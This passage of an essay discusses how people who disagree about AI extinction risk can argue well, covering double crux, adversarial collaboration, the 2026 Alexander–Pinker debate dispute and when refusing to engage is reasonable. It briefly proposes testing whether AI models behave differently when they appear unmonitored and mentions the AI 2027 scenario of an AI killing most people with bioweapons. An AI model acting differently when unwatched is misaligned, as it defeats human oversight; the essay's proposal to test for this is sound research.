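Suppose Dan would put the risk at 1% without any particular arguments, and has five independent reasons for concern, each of which doubles the odds. Together they multiply the odds by 32 and raise his estimate to about 24%. If Cora completely refutes one of them, his estimate drops to about 14%, which is a large change but still leaves him far above 1%. Dan can therefore say truthfully that none of his five reasons is a crux for whether the risk is above 1%, even though he would give up his view if he lost all five.

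Lewis's objection fits the finding in Rosenberg and colleagues' study that the best shared question would have removed only about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair. It also suggests that someone told to find a crux may pick one reason, exaggerate its importance, and then keep the same opinion after losing the argument about it. The other person may take this for dishonesty.

When there is no double crux, Cora and Dan could each write down a likelihood ratio for each of the five reasons. This takes longer, but it would show whether they disagree a lot about one reason or a little about each. Trying double crux first is still reasonable, since finding no crux is also informative. Even people who like the method don't always use it. In *no77e's Shortform*, no77e thought it a waste that nobody had systematically applied double crux to the MIRI conversations, a series of published discussions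 about AI alignment.

### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree about a theory can often run an experiment, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted opponents to do this together. He preferred this to the usual exchange of critical papers, in which each side tries to win. Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since promoted the method widely. Their rules and Kahneman's come to roughly this:

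1. Each side describes the other's position until the other accepts the description as fair.
2. They design a test that both consider fair and that could change both their minds.
3. Before seeing the results, each side writes down what it expects and how it would interpret an unwelcome result.
4. A neutral person, whom both sides accept from the start, supervises the work and settles disputes about procedure.
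5. They publish the results together, whoever turns out to be right, and explain any disagreement that remains.

Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, report a success from 2026. Two camps of researchers agreed that people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. They disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. The researchers used language models to organise the competing claims and suggest experiments, then refined the designs themselves and ran two. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged when they saw the results. (Clark and Tetlock were among the authors, and the study didn't compare its method with any other, so it can't show how much the rules or the language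 models helped.)

Cora and Dan have no such experiment to run. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants followed much of the same procedure, but they were arguing about what will happen by 2100, and even their best intermediate questions wouldn't resolve until 2030. An undated Effective Altruism Forum post, *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, raises the concern that both sides would rely too much on thought experiments to settle the dispute, and that people might take part only to prove the other side wrong. It adds that one of Kahneman's collaborations went eight years without agreement, even though it had experiments to draw on.

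One commenter on the post thought the main difficulty would be finding a competent skeptic who cared enough to do the work. Another pointed to a 2019 adversarial collaboration contest on Scott Alexander's old blog, Slate Star Codex, in which coordination took a lot of effort and many teams dropped out.

People who disagree about extinction might do better with a smaller project, such as testing whether AI models behave differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring them. They could design the test together and agree beforehand how much each result should change their views. This wouldn't settle the question of extinction, but it would give both sides practice at conceding a point under terms they had accepted.

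### Alexander's challenge to Pinker

On 20 September 2026, Alexander posted on X challenging Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI risk, at any time and place. He said Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. The debate would have ended with an audience vote, with stakes of $5,000 against $1,000, according to a link in Shapira's episode notes.

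In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate six days later. He thought such debates force a complicated issue into two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that the result depends partly on who is in the audience. He had won one before and hadn't found it edifying. He also thought a bet should be on a verifiable prediction, not on who could win over a crowd. He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander warmly and denied ever calling him names, but still described most doom scenarios as preposterous.

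According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying a report by The Decoder, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and thinks careful engineering and independent oversight will do more to address them than stories of doom.

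Alexander replied in a letter of his own that he agreed debates are bad for finding the truth, but that this had never been his aim. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, and wanted to read it back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. This would show an audience how reliable a famous commentator has been. Pinker was right that a staged debate is a poor way to find out who is correct about AI, but Alexander was judging the proposal by a different standard, and he was right that a public figure should have to answer for what he has told the public.

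It is harder to say whether Pinker was dishonourable. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that people who worry about AI begin with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious assumption after another in a chain of abstract reasoning. That criticises their argument, but he also says that they share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which invites readers to judge the argument by who its supporters associate with.

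Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He then reviews Pinker's record. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (Aaronson, 2022) describes exchanges that Pinker and Alexander took part in that year. Gary Marcus had pointed out that language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that the models would improve exponentially.

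These failures count against Pinker's theory of intelligence because the theory seems to have led him to make those predictions. Alexander also cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any one benchmark. If abilities were as separate as Pinker suggests, they shouldn't rise together so consistently. But a single factor among test scores doesn't show how much power over the world a higher score would bring, and Pinker's point about having to learn from experiments still applies. Even though he was wrong about arithmetic, he could also be right that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

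Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually but says nobody has a compelling argument for where. That is a good reply to anyone who is sure progress will stop just short of human ability, but it also means nobody can be sure that progress will continue far enough for an AI to overpower humanity.

In November, Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, whose first part is headed "Really? Really?" He turned to Alexander's record, beginning with *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker pointed out that 2027, the year the scenario's authors considered most likely when they published it, was only about six weeks away.

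This is weaker than Alexander's criticism of him, because even the most likely year can be unlikely. Suppose the authors had given 2027 a 15% chance and a skeptic had given it 1%. If the predicted event didn't happen that year, the evidence would favour the skeptic by only about 1.2 to 1. Pinker does mention that the authors' median dates were later.

The argument continued after the debate was refused, and may have improved, since each man had time to look up what the other had written and readers can check the quotations. An email exchange with Pinker had already helped change Hanania's views. In that exchange, Hanania suggested that arguments over IQ had primed people to imagine a single scale of intelligence across species and machines. Alexander uses the same IQ research, and similar findings in rats and other animals, as evidence that such a scale exists. Pinker and Alexander could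 productively discuss by letter what those correlations imply about machines. They could also bet on the abilities of the next few models, which would suit Pinker's preference for verifiable predictions and Alexander's wish to hold him to them.

### Is it ever reasonable to refuse to listen?

Nobody can answer everyone, and some people argue in bad faith or only want attention. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), Jeremy Fantl gives a more surprising reason not to engage. He argues that you can sometimes know an argument is misleading even after you have studied it and failed to find the flaw.

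Someone who doesn't know much algebra may find every step of a trick proof that 1 equals 2 convincing and never spot the division by zero. They still know that 1 doesn't equal 2, and it would be silly to become less sure. Fantl says that being open-minded towards an argument means being willing to let it persuade you if you find every step compelling and can't locate a mistake. So if you know the conclusion is false, you shouldn't be open-minded towards the argument. He thinks you often shouldn't engage with it closed-mindedly either, partly because you are likely to mislead the other person about what you are doing, which means that sometimes you shouldn't engage at all.

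One worry is that this would excuse any dogmatist. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a puzzle of this kind. If you know something is true, all evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems you could decide now to ignore any that turns up later. Gilbert Harman's answer is that you may know something today and no longer know it tomorrow, because of new evidence.

Fantl's argument is convincing when people have knowledge, but hardly anyone has it about the risk from AI. Cora doesn't know that there will be no catastrophe, and she doesn't claim to, since she puts the chance at 0.1%. Dan himself thinks catastrophe is unlikely. If either of them studies a good argument and can't find a flaw, they ought to change their estimate at least a little. They can still refuse a conversation because it would waste their time or because the other person lies, but not because they already know the answer.

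Refusing to engage can also make it harder to discover that you are wrong. Suppose Dan decides not to listen to anyone who puts the risk below 1%, because he thinks they can't have understood the arguments. This saves him some time if he is right, but if he is wrong, he has excluded the people most likely to tell him so, and the people he still listens to will seem nearly unanimous.

Someone who thinks the risk is real is safer excluding people for how they argue than for what they conclude. He can check whether he is doing this by asking whether he would also exclude someone on his own side who argued the same way. He could also ask skeptics to name the two or three people who make their case best, and read those people even if he has never thought much of them. Otherwise he will probably choose opponents he finds easy to answer.

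Reading someone requires much less of them than debating them. Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, includes a passage by Alexander about people who had lost all respect for Pinker because of his views on AI. Alexander, who wrote it before he and Pinker quarrelled, thought respect was irrelevant. He advised these people to treat Pinker as a source of ideas to evaluate, some of which they wouldn't have thought of themselves, and to discard the bad ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post similarly suggested that people could map the skeptics' arguments from published work, even if no skeptic agreed to take part. Dan can test his view against Cora's best arguments in this way even if she never answers his emails.
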